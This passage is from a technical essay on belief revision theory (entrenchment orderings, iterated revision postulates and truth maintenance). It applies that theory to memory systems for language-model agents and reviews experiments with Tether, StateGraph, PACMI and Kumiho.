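These postulates rule out circular choices. Suppose an agent has three notes, p, q and r. When it must give up p∧q it drops only p, when it must give up q∧r it drops only q, and when it must give up p∧r it drops only r. Each choice is compatible with the six basic postulates, but together they would require p < q, q < r and r < p. Which notes survive a series of such conflicts then depends on which conflict the agent handles first. A system that asks a language model to settle each conflict separately could easily behave like this, and a tester can check for it by presenting a conflict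 between each pair of notes.

### Ranking only the stored entries

An entrenchment ordering covers infinitely many sentences, but an agent can rank only the entries in its store. In the 1990s Mary-Anne Williams defined a version for finite bases, called ensconcement. It ranks the entries so that any two are comparable, with logical truths at the top. No other entry may follow from the entries ranked strictly above it. An agent that ranks "Ana has a peanut allergy" above "Ana has a food allergy" breaks this condition.

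The ranks of the entries determine the ranks of everything that follows from them. To find the rank of a sentence, the agent adds entries one rank at a time, starting from the highest, until the entries added so far imply the sentence. The sentence gets the rank of the last entries added.

For example, the agent with the notes about Ana's dental insurance (q) might rank them like this:

- Rank 3: p→q and r→q, the rules about full-time staff and union members.
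- Rank 2: p, "Ana works full time".
- Rank 1: r, "Ana belongs to the union", and u, "Ana's birthday is 3 May".

The two rules don't imply q on their own, but they do together with p, so q has rank 2. When the agent gives up q, Williams's contraction keeps an entry β if the entries ranked above q imply q∨β. Only the two rules rank above q, and they imply neither q∨p nor q∨r, so the contraction removes p and r, as it should. But it also removes the birthday, u, because the rules don't imply q∨u. This violates Relevance, since the birthday has nothing to do with insurance.

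An agent can avoid this loss by running the earlier procedure for finding one remainder in the order of the ranking. Starting from the top, it accepts both rules, rejects p and r, and accepts u. If entries tie, the agent can run the procedure in every order that respects the ranking and keep only the entries that all the results share. Both methods are partial meet contractions, so they satisfy Relevance.

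The procedure also makes consistent choices about conjunctions, provided only that the agent's list is sorted without ties. Suppose the agent gives up p∧q and its final list does not imply p. Each entry it rejected would, together with the entries already accepted, have implied p∧q and therefore p. The procedure for giving up p alone would have rejected the same entries and accepted the rest. So giving up a conjunction always has the same result as giving up one of its parts, which is what the supplementary postulates are meant to ensure.

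### Rankings an agent could compute

The theory gives no method for ranking beliefs. Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers limited guidance on how to obtain such rankings from users, data or experts. In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, which describes Kumiho, Park (2026) considers ranking beliefs by how recent they are, how many other beliefs depend on them, and how much confidence a model assigns to them. Beliefs could also be ranked by the reliability of their source.

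Recency is the easiest ranking to compute. It works well when the old entry has probably gone out of date, as with most preferences and personal circumstances. But in those cases the agent often doesn't need a ranking, because dating the entries removes the conflict. A ranking is most useful when one of two entries must be a mistake, and then a later date is only weak evidence that an entry is correct. If a later entry wrongly gave Grosseto as the capital of India, ranking by recency would keep it over the correct one.

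The agent also has to decide when an old belief counts as recent again. Booth and Meyer (2011) point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* that hearing something one already believes can strengthen the belief, so a belief should probably count as recent again when a user repeats it. The agent's own summaries should not have this effect, because the notes it rewrites most often would then become the hardest to correct.

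Ranking by source would keep New Delhi if the agent trusts its reference works more than the list it has just read. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* calls conflict resolution based on provenance "essential infrastructure" for agents that share and update common knowledge. Sources also let an agent correct several entries at once. In an example from *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025), someone believes that Mario comes from Brighton, then doubts it on learning that he is a pathological liar. If an agent has given each of Mario's statements a fixed score, it must find and change them all. If it looks up the source whenever a conflict arises, it only has to change its opinion of Mario. However, ranking by source leaves many ties, because a personal assistant gets most of its notes from one user.

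Ranking beliefs by their number of dependents seems closest to Gärdenfors's idea, since a belief that supports many others is useful in inquiry. But this ranking conflicts with Dominance, which requires a belief's consequences to be at least as entrenched as the belief itself. Suppose the agent has stored a conclusion that follows from p alone. The conclusion and everything that depends on it also depend on p, so p has more dependents and ranks higher than the conclusion.

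Ranking beliefs by how many things depend on them also protects old mistakes. A wrong payment address becomes harder to remove with each scheduled transfer that relies on it, even though the transfers are not evidence that the address is right. The number of dependents is a good measure of how much damage an error could do. An agent should therefore use it to decide how carefully to check a belief, but use something else to decide whether to keep it.

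Park raises similar doubts. Ranking by recency favours new beliefs whatever the evidence for them, counting dependents favours well-connected beliefs even if the connections are weak, and confidence scores are only as good as the model's judgement. Confidence scores would have a further problem even if that judgement were perfect.

### Why probabilities do not fit

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to p, "Ana works full time", and 0.8 to r, "Ana belongs to the union", and the two are independent. The probability that both are true, p∧r, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Under conjunctiveness, p∧r would have the same rank as its weaker part, 0.8. Probabilities therefore violate conjunctiveness whenever two uncertain beliefs are independent.

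Suppose the agent learns that one of the two notes may be wrong, and it contracts by p∧r with probabilities as its entrenchment ordering. Under the rule, the agent keeps p if p∧r is less entrenched than (p∧r)∨p, which is equivalent to p. The probability of p∧r is 0.72 and that of p is 0.9, so the agent keeps p. It also keeps r, which has a probability of 0.8. But p and r together imply p∧r, so the agent still believes what it was meant to give up, which violates Success.

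The gap between probability and entrenchment grows with the number of beliefs. If a store holds a hundred independent notes, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. An entrenchment ordering would put the conjunction of all hundred on the same level as a single note.

The whole numbers in the table of worlds do fit the conditions. Wolfgang Spohn built a theory of belief, called ranking theory, around such numbers. They behave roughly like orders of magnitude of improbability. If p has a one in ten chance of being wrong and r has a one in a thousand chance, the chance that at least one is wrong is 10.09%, barely more than for p alone. So a designer could sort confidence scores into a few widely spaced classes and use those as ranks. This works for conflicts among a handful of notes but not for a claim about the whole store. A later section discusses whether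 an agent should use probabilities instead of ranked beliefs.

### Different rankings for different beliefs

Park suggests that the right ranking depends on the type of belief. Preferences, such as a liking for cool colours, would rank by recency. Facts, such as the port an API runs on, would rank by the number of sources that support them. Inferences, such as the likely cause of a failed deployment, would rank by the model's confidence.

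This is sensible when two beliefs of the same type conflict, but beliefs of different types can also conflict. Suppose an agent has stored the fact that a server runs on port 8080, which two documents support, and has inferred with a confidence of 0.7 that the firewall blocks that port. A test then shows that people outside can reach the server. The agent must give up the fact or the inference, and there is no natural way to compare the support of two documents with a confidence of 0.7.

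Park names three ways of merging the rankings into one total order and leaves the choice open:

- Lexicographic priority puts one type first, for instance by ranking all facts above all inferences. A claim from one doubtful web page would then outrank a careful inference from ten good ones.
- A weighted combination adds the scores up. Someone has to decide how many days of recency are worth one extra source, and the outcome of a conflict may depend on that number.
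- Pareto dominance ranks one belief above another only if it is at least as good by every measure and better by at least one. This avoids arbitrary weights but leaves many pairs unranked.

Treating the unranked pairs as ties does not help. Suppose x is newer and better supported than y, while z is older but better supported than both. Then x ranks above y, and z is unranked against both. If the agent counts unranked pairs as ties, x ties with z and z ties with y, so Transitivity would make x and y tie even though x ranks above y.

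One could instead accept that some beliefs are not comparable. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz developed a version of entrenchment that allows this, in which a contraction can have several acceptable results. An agent could show these results to the user, or keep only the beliefs common to all of them. In the server case, it would then rely on neither the belief about the port nor the one about the firewall until it had checked one of them. This seems better than a weighted score, which would produce an answer even when the evidence does not favour one.

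Kumiho uses none of these rankings when it deletes a belief. Park leaves open whether the system satisfies the two supplementary postulates, because nobody has constructed a suitable ordering for it.

### Why one ordering is not enough

An ordering determines what an agent believes after one revision, but the agent then needs a new ordering for the next. As Booth and Meyer explain, the AGM postulates determine which worlds come first after a revision but not how to arrange the rest. The agent can't keep the old ordering, because Minimality puts every sentence outside the belief set K at the bottom. A newly accepted belief would therefore be among the first given up in the next conflict.

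Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this in 1997. They applied revision to the agent's whole epistemic state, E, which includes its ordering as well as its beliefs. Let Bel(E) be the beliefs in that state. Their four postulates are:

- DP1: if q implies p, then Bel((E \* p) \* q) = Bel(E \* q).
- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then Bel((E \* p) \* q) = Bel(E \* q).
- DP3: if p ∈ Bel(E \* q), then p ∈ Bel((E \* p) \* q).
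- DP4: if ¬p ∉ Bel(E \* q), then ¬p ∉ Bel((E \* p) \* q).

Under DP1, a message makes no difference if a more specific one follows it. Under DP2, a message makes no difference if the next one contradicts it. DP3 requires that if learning q alone would lead the agent to believe p, the agent also believes p after learning p and then q. DP4 requires that if learning q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, learning p and then q does not either.

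In terms of worlds, learning p must not change the order among the p-worlds (DP1) or among the ¬p-worlds (DP2). If a p-world was ahead of a ¬p-world, or level with it, it must not fall behind or lose its lead (DP3 and DP4). This leaves open how far the p-worlds move forward, and three well-known operators answer that differently:

- Natural revision, due to Craig Boutilier, moves only the nearest p-worlds to the front and leaves the others in their old order.
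- Lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak, puts all p-worlds ahead of all ¬p-worlds.
- Restrained revision, which Booth and Meyer introduced, moves the nearest p-worlds to the front, and elsewhere puts p-worlds first only where there was a tie.

For example, an agent planning a dinner believes that Ben is vegetarian (v) and has no view about whether he is allergic to nuts (n). It then learns that he is allergic.

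| World | Before | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v and n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v but not n | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| n but not v | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

All three versions of the agent now believe that Ben is a vegetarian with a nut allergy, but they will believe different things after the next message.

Suppose Ben says that he eats meat. The restrained and lexicographic agents keep their belief about the allergy. The natural agent no longer has a view about it, because the two worlds without v are still tied. An unrelated correction has made it forget a dangerous allergy. Darwiche and Pearl made the same objection using an animal that looks like a red bird. When it turns out not to be a bird, natural revision also gives up the belief that it is red.

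Natural revision nevertheless satisfies all four of their postulates. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, and Booth and Meyer independently proposed a further one to exclude it:

Independence: if ¬p ∉ Bel(E \* q), then p ∈ Bel((E \* p) \* q).

Independence requires an agent that knew of the allergy to keep believing in it after learning that Ben eats meat, provided that this news alone would not have made the agent reject the allergy. It implies DP3 and DP4. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) describes Independence as a standard postulate.

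Suppose that, instead of hearing that Ben eats meat, the agent hears from his sister that exactly one of the two notes is true. The lexicographic agent keeps the more recent note and believes that Ben is allergic but not vegetarian. The restrained agent goes by its older ordering and believes that he is vegetarian but not allergic. The lexicographic answer is safer here, but only by luck, because neither operator's result depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If the lexicographic agent had first believed in the allergy and then heard that Ben was vegetarian, it would have dropped its belief in the allergy.

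Some examples in the literature favor restrained revision over lexicographic revision, and others count against it. Booth and Meyer describe a visitor to a wildlife park who sees a red creature in the distance. A local says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the local's more recent claim, so the visitor must conclude that the creature isn't red. Restrained revision keeps the visitor's earlier belief that it is red. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone believes that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. Strong evidence against John arrives, followed by strong evidence against Mary. Under restrained revision, one concludes that Mary did it alone, whereas Darwiche and Pearl thought that one should suspect both. The examples differ in whether the later information deserves more trust than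 the earlier beliefs, and the order of arrival does not determine that.

Many agents use lexicographic revision even though their designers didn't choose it. An agent that works out its beliefs from the latest message backwards, as in the liberation model, gets the same result as lexicographic revision starting from no beliefs. It therefore satisfies DP1 to DP4 and Independence, provided that it detects every conflict. Liberatore proves that lexicographic revision can reverse the order of two situations but can never make them equally plausible once they differ. An agent that has come to favour Boston over Denver as Ana's home therefore can't become neutral between them by learning more sentences in this way, and has to withdraw one of the old messages instead.

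### The objection to the second postulate

DP2 causes problems when the first message contains more than one claim, though it looks harmless when the second message is just the negation of the first. *Multiple Iterated Belief Revision without Independence* (Kern-Isberner, 2015) uses the example of an electric circuit with an adder and a multiplier. Let a be "the adder works" and m be "the multiplier works". An agent with no view about either learns a∧m, and later learns ¬a.

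Since ¬a implies ¬(a∧m), DP2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed if it had learned only ¬a. It must therefore give up m, the belief that the multiplier works, even though the new message was only about the adder. If the agent had learned a and m in two separate messages, DP2 would not require this, and the agent would keep m under lexicographic or restrained revision.

The drawback of dropping DP2 is that none of the other three postulates forces an agent to retain more of its old beliefs than AGM does, as Jin and Thielscher show. AGM permits an agent to keep only the new message after a conflict, and they prove that this "amnesic" operator also satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4. But Independence excludes the operator, as DP2 does. If someone confirms Ana's birthday and the agent then learns that she does not live in Seattle, Independence requires it to remember the birthday.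 A designer who adopts Independence can therefore give up DP2 without permitting amnesia.

The earlier advice to write one fact per entry also helps here, because an agent with a belief base then keeps {m} when it gives up a. But if both claims came from the same careless inspection, the faulty adder is a reason to doubt the multiplier too. Since DP2 always discards the second claim and splitting the message always preserves it, the agent should also record that the two claims came from one inspection.

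### When the ordering only repeats the choice

The rule that derives a contraction from an ordering also has a converse, which Tettamanzi states:

p ≤ q if and only if p ∉ K ÷ (p∧q) or p∧q is a logical truth.

One can find out which of two beliefs is less entrenched by asking the agent to give up their conjunction and seeing which belief it drops. The orderings that meet the five conditions correspond one-to-one with the contractions that satisfy all eight AGM postulates for contraction, so either can be derived from the other. The rule "give up the least entrenched belief" therefore gives no guidance if the only way to find the ordering is to ask the agent what it would give up.

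Ranking beliefs by how hard they are to give up guides an agent's revisions when the ranking comes from something recorded before the conflict, such as each note's source. The designer can then inspect the ranking in advance, and a single sorted list settles unforeseen conflicts without preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that ranks two notes only after seeing them conflict is just choosing between them, even if the designer calls its score a ranking.

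In the case of the stained ring, an agent that ranks general laws above single facts will keep its belief about the chemistry, but this ranking doesn't settle whether to give up the belief about the bottle or the one about the ring. If the label on the bottle and the jeweller's receipt are equally trustworthy, asking which belief is less entrenched is the same as asking which one to give up. The agent should stop relying on both beliefs and have someone test the acid.

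## Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

If the test shows that the acid is sulphuric after all, the ring cannot be gold, and the speaker has to reconsider any conclusions that depended on its being gold, such as what it is worth and how much to insure it for. An agent may have saved each of these conclusions as a separate note. Nothing in the insurance note contradicts the finding that the ring isn't gold, so the agent will probably overlook that note unless it has recorded which beliefs depend on which. Computer scientists were writing programs to keep such records several years before the AGM theory appeared.

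### Truth maintenance

McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces truth maintenance systems to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle's system is a module that tracks beliefs for a larger problem-solving program. It stores nodes, which stand for beliefs, and reasons, also called justifications. Each reason has the form (I, O, c), where I and O are sets of nodes called the inlist and the outlist, and c is a single node. The reason requires the program to believe c if it believes every node in I and no node in O.

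Every node is labelled "in" if the program believes it and "out" if it does not. Not believing a node is different from believing that it is false. In Doyle (1992), *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, a labelling is legal if it obeys every reason and every "in" node has a noncircular argument supporting it.

The notes about Ana's dental insurance show how this works. The four notes p, p→q, r and r→q are premises, so each has a reason with two empty lists, such as ({}, {}, p). There are two reasons for q, "Ana has dental insurance":

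({p, p→q}, {}, q)

({r, r→q}, {}, q)

The agent has also concluded from q that Ana's next check-up will be free, which we can call b, so it has stored the reason ({q}, {}, b). All six nodes are in. Then things change:

1. Ana goes part time. The agent deletes the reason for p, and p goes out.
2. The module suspends the labels of q and b, because their arguments may have relied on p.
3. It looks for other arguments. Both r and r→q are still in, so q comes back in, and so does b.
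4. Ana leaves the union. Now r goes out, no valid reason for q remains, and q and b go out.
5. Ana rejoins the union. The agent restores the reason for r, and q and b come back in, because the module never deleted the reasons for them.

The module has to suspend labels before looking for other arguments because reasons can be circular. Suppose the agent inferred from a calendar setting that Ana is on Pacific time, and from this that she is on the West Coast. Suppose it also stored the reverse inference, from the West Coast to Pacific time. If the module labeled a belief "out" only once every reason for it had failed, these two beliefs would keep each other "in" even after the calendar setting turned out to be wrong.

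Outlists allow the module to make assumptions. Cn cannot represent the assumption that facts persist, but a reason can:

({Ana lived in Seattle in March}, {Ana has moved since March}, Ana lives in Seattle now)

The conclusion is in until the agent learns of a move, and then it goes out, even though the agent has only added information. The drawback is that more than one labelling may be legal. If the agent believes that dinner is on Friday unless it believes that dinner is on Saturday, and the reverse, then it can legally label either day in and the other out. Doyle's program tried to choose the labelling closest to its current one, but only approximately, because finding the closest one exactly was too slow.

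The module has no information about what its nodes mean, so the larger program has to mark which ones are contradictions. A backtracking routine then looks for an assumption behind the contradiction and defeats it. If the contradiction follows from premises alone, it stays in. Doyle complains that many descriptions of the module wrongly credit it with keeping beliefs consistent.

Doyle's contraction also differs from contraction of a belief base, because he equates it with removing every reason for a node. An agent could give up q by deleting the two reasons for it while keeping the notes p, p→q, r and r→q. Under Cn this violates Success, since q still follows from the four notes. The deletion counts as a contraction only if nothing follows without a recorded reason.

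Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (1986) labels each node with the sets of assumptions that support it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PACMI*, a paper on agent memory, that this allows several contexts to exist side by side, whereas Doyle's system describes one state of belief at a time. The label of q would consist of {p, p→q} and {r, r→q}, so the program can tell from the label that q survives without p. These two sets are also the kernels of q. Almeida and Casals accordingly see truth maintenance as a forerunner of both kernel contraction and belief bases. De Kleer's system also shares a drawback with kernel contraction, because the number of sets in a label can grow exponentially.

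### Whether a belief needs a standing reason

Doyle's system is the standard example of a foundations theory, which holds that a rational agent should keep a belief if and only if the agent has a satisfactory reason for it. In a coherence theory, a belief only has to fit with the agent's other beliefs, however the agent came by it. AGM is the standard example, since its belief set K doesn't distinguish conclusions from premises.

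Peter Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman preferred coherence theories. Harman pointed to experiments in which people rarely remembered their reasons, and often kept a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. He thought this was largely rational, because people are entitled to keep a belief until they have a special reason to give it up. Gärdenfors argued that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that people rarely have to withdraw a justification. He added that an entrenchment ordering can already contain this information. If Oscar wears his hat only because it is raining, a suitable ordering makes an agent that stops believing it is raining also stop believing that Oscar is wearing his hat, just as the ordering of worlds did for Ana's time zone.

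Doyle replied to each argument. A useful program need not reason as people do. It can also follow Harman's principle by giving each belief p a reason with an outlist:

({}, {"p has been directly challenged"}, p)

Doyle pointed out that if an entrenchment ordering contains everything the reasons do, the agent has to update the ordering whenever the reasons change, which should be at least as much work as updating the reasons themselves. When no outlists are involved, relabelling takes time at worst cubic in the number of beliefs that the reasons mention. The ordering also doesn't contain quite the same information as the reasons. Under Wolfgang Spohn's definition, p is a reason for q if the agent always loses q when it gives up p. Gärdenfors himself noticed that this allows p to be a reason for q, q for r, and r for p.

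Doyle's case is stronger for an AI agent than for a person. Someone who has believed for years that Canberra is the capital of Australia has no use for a record of where they read it. But an agent stores addresses, prices and software versions, and the justifications for such beliefs often fail. The psychological argument also has little force for an agent, since its memory doesn't need to have human weaknesses.

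Belief bases fall between the foundations theory and the coherence theory. Beliefs that merely follow from a base B fit the foundations theory, because they disappear with the entries that support them, but the entries fit the coherence theory, because they need no reason and stay until something conflicts with them. This compromise is reasonable as long as the entries are independent of one another.

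In *Coherentist Contraction*, Hansson requires at least that contraction should not make coherent beliefs incoherent. His example is someone who believes that they posted a letter and that a colleague in Buenos Aires has read it. If they gave up only the belief that they had posted the letter, their beliefs would be logically consistent but very odd. A base that contained only these two entries would require this result. The person could prevent it by storing a third entry, "if the colleague has read the letter, I posted it". This entry and the belief that the colleague has read the letter together imply that the person posted it, so they would have to give up one of those two entries as well.

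### Conclusions saved as separate entries

The extra rule works for the letter because the colleague could not have read it unless someone had posted it. Most conclusions do not imply their premises in this way. In the earlier base {s, s→w, w}, the agent had worked out Ana's time zone (w) from her city (s) and kept w after giving up s. Under Relevance and Core-retainment, the agent may remove w only if w helps some set of entries to imply s, which it does not. The agent must therefore keep w, even though it has given up the belief that supported it.

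An agent could avoid keeping outdated conclusions by never saving them and deriving them again whenever it needs them. This requires extra model calls, and it is impossible for test results. For example, "The library passed its security scan" doesn't follow logically from anything else in the store, but it may stop being true when a signing key expires.

The alternative is to record what each conclusion depends on. A belief base can do this by storing a conditional in place of the conclusion. If v is "the library passes" and k is "its key is valid", the base would be {k, k→v} instead of {k, v}. Giving up k then removes v as well. If the store keeps v as an entry with a link to k, a tester should leave v out of the base when checking Relevance, because the agent does not hold v independently.

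Three systems from late 2026, called Tether, StateGraph and PACMI, record such dependencies for language-model agents. Their designs differ, but the three papers have six authors in common, and each uses a benchmark its own authors built. Their results should therefore not count as three independent confirmations.

### Withdrawing conclusions when the agent reads them

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, describe an agent that publishes software libraries, models and datasets. It must verify each one, but checks are slow or cost money, so it remembers earlier verdicts. In one simulated history, a user shares a list of components in session 1. A library called grouse v2 depends on a model, which depends on a signing key called onyx v4. All three pass. In session 23 the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, and in session 29 asks the agent to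 publish grouse v2. A search of the memory finds the library's passing verdict but nothing about the key, and the agent publishes the library.

Zep's engine, Graphiti, does not solve this problem, because it looks for contradictions. "Someone revoked onyx v4" and "grouse v2 passed verification" do not contradict each other or even mention the same thing.

Tether adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions that the verdict depends on. The language model that maintains the memory fills in this field when it records the verdict, because it can usually see the dependencies then. When the agent later retrieves a passing verdict, a simple program follows the links through the whole store. If it finds a failure anywhere along them, it shows the agent "unknown" instead of "passed". The agent then runs a new check.

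Wang and colleagues tested this using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna on 2,903 requests to publish an object, in 60 simulated worlds. In 1,364 of these requests, the object should have failed because of something it depended on. The table shows the share of those 1,364 that the agent published anyway, and the average number of checks per request across all 2,903. "Plain facts" is Tether without the links, and A-Mem is a system that connects related notes.

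| Memory | Published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well mainly because the agent rechecked most objects instead of relying on them. A longer context only partly solved the problem for plain facts. When both the model that wrote the memory and the agent that read it could see the entire store, the agent still published 25% of these objects. Marking every verdict as unknown after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks.

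These tests also bear on Gärdenfors's argument about the burden of bookkeeping. The links took up 11% of Tether's store, and recording them used 21% more tokens. Following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. A computer needs few resources to keep track of the links, but getting them right is harder.

### Why withdrawn verdicts return

Each time the agent reads from memory, Tether works out which verdicts to withhold because a dependency has failed. It then discards the result and leaves the stored verdicts unchanged. If a later check finds that the signing key is valid after all, the key's own record changes to "passed". At the next read, the program follows the links from grouse v2, finds no failure, and shows the old verdict again, so nobody has to remember that it was withdrawn or decide to restore it.

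This amounts to storing the conditional k→v and deriving v from it and k. Giving up k leaves the conditional in place, so adding k back yields v again. Doyle's module gets the same result by keeping the reasons for a node that is no longer believed. Reconsideration also needs a ranking of beliefs.

Beliefs that return this way do not cause the trouble that Recovery does. If the reader in the Cleopatra example had recorded that the beliefs about the son and the daughter both depended on the book being a history, a separate report that Cleopatra had a child would restore neither. If the friend admitted confusing two books, both beliefs would return.

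Wang and colleagues also tried a version that wrote "unknown" into the store whenever a dependency failed. With the same links, the agent published 2.0% of the objects with upstream failures, compared with 0.3% without this change. The model maintaining the memory treated these entries as reported results. It became worse at recording which objects had themselves failed, and it changed 53 of the entries back to "passed".

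The automatic return has one exception. Tether also withholds a verdict if the store mentions a newer version of anything the verdict depends on, because it cannot distinguish harmless version changes from harmful ones. The restriction stays even if the older version is sound and passes a new check, so the agent has to repeat the check at each later request while the newer version is on record.

Tether also cannot represent alternative support. It gives each verdict a single list of dependencies and withholds the verdict if any of them fails. This is correct for software that needs all its components, but not for Ana's dental insurance, where either her job or her union membership is enough. Tether would withhold q as soon as she went part time. The mistake would be minor, since "unknown" only prompts the agent to make an unnecessary check.

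### Dependencies that the agent fails to record

Tether did so well partly because users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the verdict. The agent published 9.4% of the objects with upstream failures when users stated the dependencies in an earlier session, and 22.1% when they stated them in a later one, although the 22.1% figure comes from few worlds.

The links were missing for two reasons. If the dependencies came before the verdict, the model recorded exactly the links whose statements it retrieved along with the verdict. If they came afterwards, it had to change a verdict it had already stored, and it often saved the dependency as a separate fact instead. The program that follows the links hardly ever caused the error. The agent published 1 of 370 such objects when the chain was complete, compared with 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

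Weaker models made this worse. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B maintained the memory and acted on it, Tether's figure was 30% because the model missed many links and failures. Tests with real security advisories for the Go programming language gave mixed results. When users forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether published no objects with upstream failures, while the memory of plain facts published 62%. When users mentioned the advisory in passing, Tether again published none, but only because of a rule about newer versions already on record. Without that rule, it would have published 54%.

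The dependencies and most of the conversations in these tests are artificial, and someone always states the dependency explicitly. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything if even one failure would be unacceptable.

### Testing whether one belief depends on another

In ordinary conversation, people rarely state what their beliefs depend on. For example, a user says they are free on Friday afternoon, and the agent plans a review for 3pm. The user later mentions a flight that afternoon. Nobody has said that the plan depends on the user being free, and an agent that searches for related notes will find many that do not depend on the user's availability, such as the agenda for the review.

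*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which is designed to find such dependencies. StateGraph first collects pairs of notes that might be connected, such as notes about the same task or notes where the user said "so" or "because". For each pair, it then prompts a language model to determine whether the second note would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all the other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second note would fail, and weak if the first note contributes to the second but the second would survive or become doubtful. If the first note makes no difference, there is no link.

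For notes that follow logically from others, this test is closely related to kernels. A strict link from p to q means p belongs to every kernel of q, so q no longer follows if p is removed. A weak link means p belongs to some kernels of q but not all.

When a note fails, StateGraph follows the strict links from it. Before withdrawing a conclusion, it searches for other current evidence that can support the conclusion by itself. It excludes evidence that depends on the failed note or on the conclusion, so beliefs cannot support each other in a circle. If it finds independent support, it keeps the conclusion. If only a weak link has failed and there is no other support, StateGraph marks the conclusion as uncertain and goes no further.

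That last rule can go wrong when a belief has two supports. Suppose StateGraph tests the links to Ana's dental insurance while she works full time and belongs to the union. Both links are weak, because either full-time work or union membership is enough to insure her. If she then goes part time and later leaves the union, StateGraph marks the insurance as uncertain but still treats "her check-up will be free" as a current fact, unless it has retested the union link in the meantime. Doyle's system would remove both beliefs.

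The tests used a benchmark of 50 short cases. In one, an order is going to 12 Elm Street. The agent has printed a label for that address, estimated from the label's route that the parcel will arrive on Thursday, and prepared an email giving that date. The customer then asks for delivery to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph correctly withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, and kept an unrelated note about a gift message.

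In 40 of the cases, other beliefs depended on the one that changed. The main score, Impact-F1, combines the share of affected beliefs that a system withdraws with the share of withdrawn beliefs that were affected. The table compares StateGraph with CUPMem, the prototype from the STALE paper, and with versions of StateGraph that each lack one part.

| System | Impact-F1 | Impact-F1, chains of three or more links | Sound beliefs wrongly withdrawn |
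|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 79.5 | 75.1 | 5.2% |
| Without the counterfactual test | 65.9 | 54.0 | 19.0% |
| Without the search for other support | 68.2 | 57.2 | 21.0% |
| Without following links | 45.6 | 17.9 | 7.0% |
| CUPMem | 64.3 | 49.1 | 10.6% |

StateGraph also used about a seventh as many tokens as CUPMem. The pattern makes sense because an agent that follows links must be selective about both the links and the conclusions it withdraws. Without the counterfactual test, a false link near the start of a chain causes more mistakes further along.

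But this evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues wrote the 50 cases themselves, ran no significance tests, and have no record of how many times they ran each system. Only ten cases have chains of three or more links, and only four were designed to test alternative support. Annotators who independently labelled some of the cases agreed only moderately on the type of dependency. The CUPMem figures come from a reimplementation. The same language model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so the same error can affect all three steps. StateGraph missed over a third of the true dependencies when collecting pairs to test.

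### Degrees of validity

Doyle's two labels may be too crude for an agent that has to decide which notes to show a language model. PACMI uses four labels. A note is active if it is still valid, and superseded if newer information has replaced it. It needs verification if something that supported it has changed. A historical-only note records a decision based on a note that needs verification, and is useful mainly for questions about the past.

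For example, an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concluded that the hotel suits the user's trip, and decided to recommend it. It then learns that the hotel is full. PACMI marks the note about rooms as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the recommendation as historical-only. For questions about the present, PACMI ranks active notes highest in its search results and superseded ones lowest. It ranks the old notes higher for questions about the past, and never deletes their text. PACMI answered 100% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 42% for a method that let a language model overwrite old notes.

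On a benchmark of 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing system, a version of A-Mem, made 29. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without that step, PACMI's errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50. Following the links between notes mattered much less, since removing it raised errors from 3 to 11 over all 300 questions, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

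The benchmark could not show much about dependencies. Wang and colleagues supplied the links by hand, so PACMI did not have to find them. Every case has the same chain of three notes, and both later notes always become invalid when the first one does. No conclusion survives through alternative support, so a system that withdrew everything later in the chain would label every note correctly. The same language model also wrote and judged the answers.

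Each case also has only six old notes. The answering model saw up to five entries, nearly always including the new information, so it could often detect that a conclusion was out of date. Tether's tests used a larger store, and what the agent read often left out the failure. When its memory held plain facts, the agent decided 657 such cases without running a check and published the failing object in 645 of them.

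## A memory system that claims to satisfy the postulates

Kumiho, a memory system that Park described in March 2026, also links beliefs to the ones they depend on. Park's main theoretical claim is that it satisfies five of the six basic postulates for revision (all but Closure, which a belief base does not need), along with Relevance and Core-retainment for deletion. Park offers proofs of this, and also argues that Kumiho is right to violate Recovery. If the proofs worked, a designer could copy the system and get these guarantees without having it do any logical reasoning. Some of the proofs fail, although a small change would repair most of the account.

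### Items, versions and tags

Kumiho keeps its memory in a graph. Each item is a named topic, such as "color-pref", with a series of snapshots that record what the agent believed about it at different times. Park calls these snapshots revisions, but "versions" avoids confusion with the operation of revision. A version never changes after it is created. A tag is a movable label, such as "current", that points to one version.

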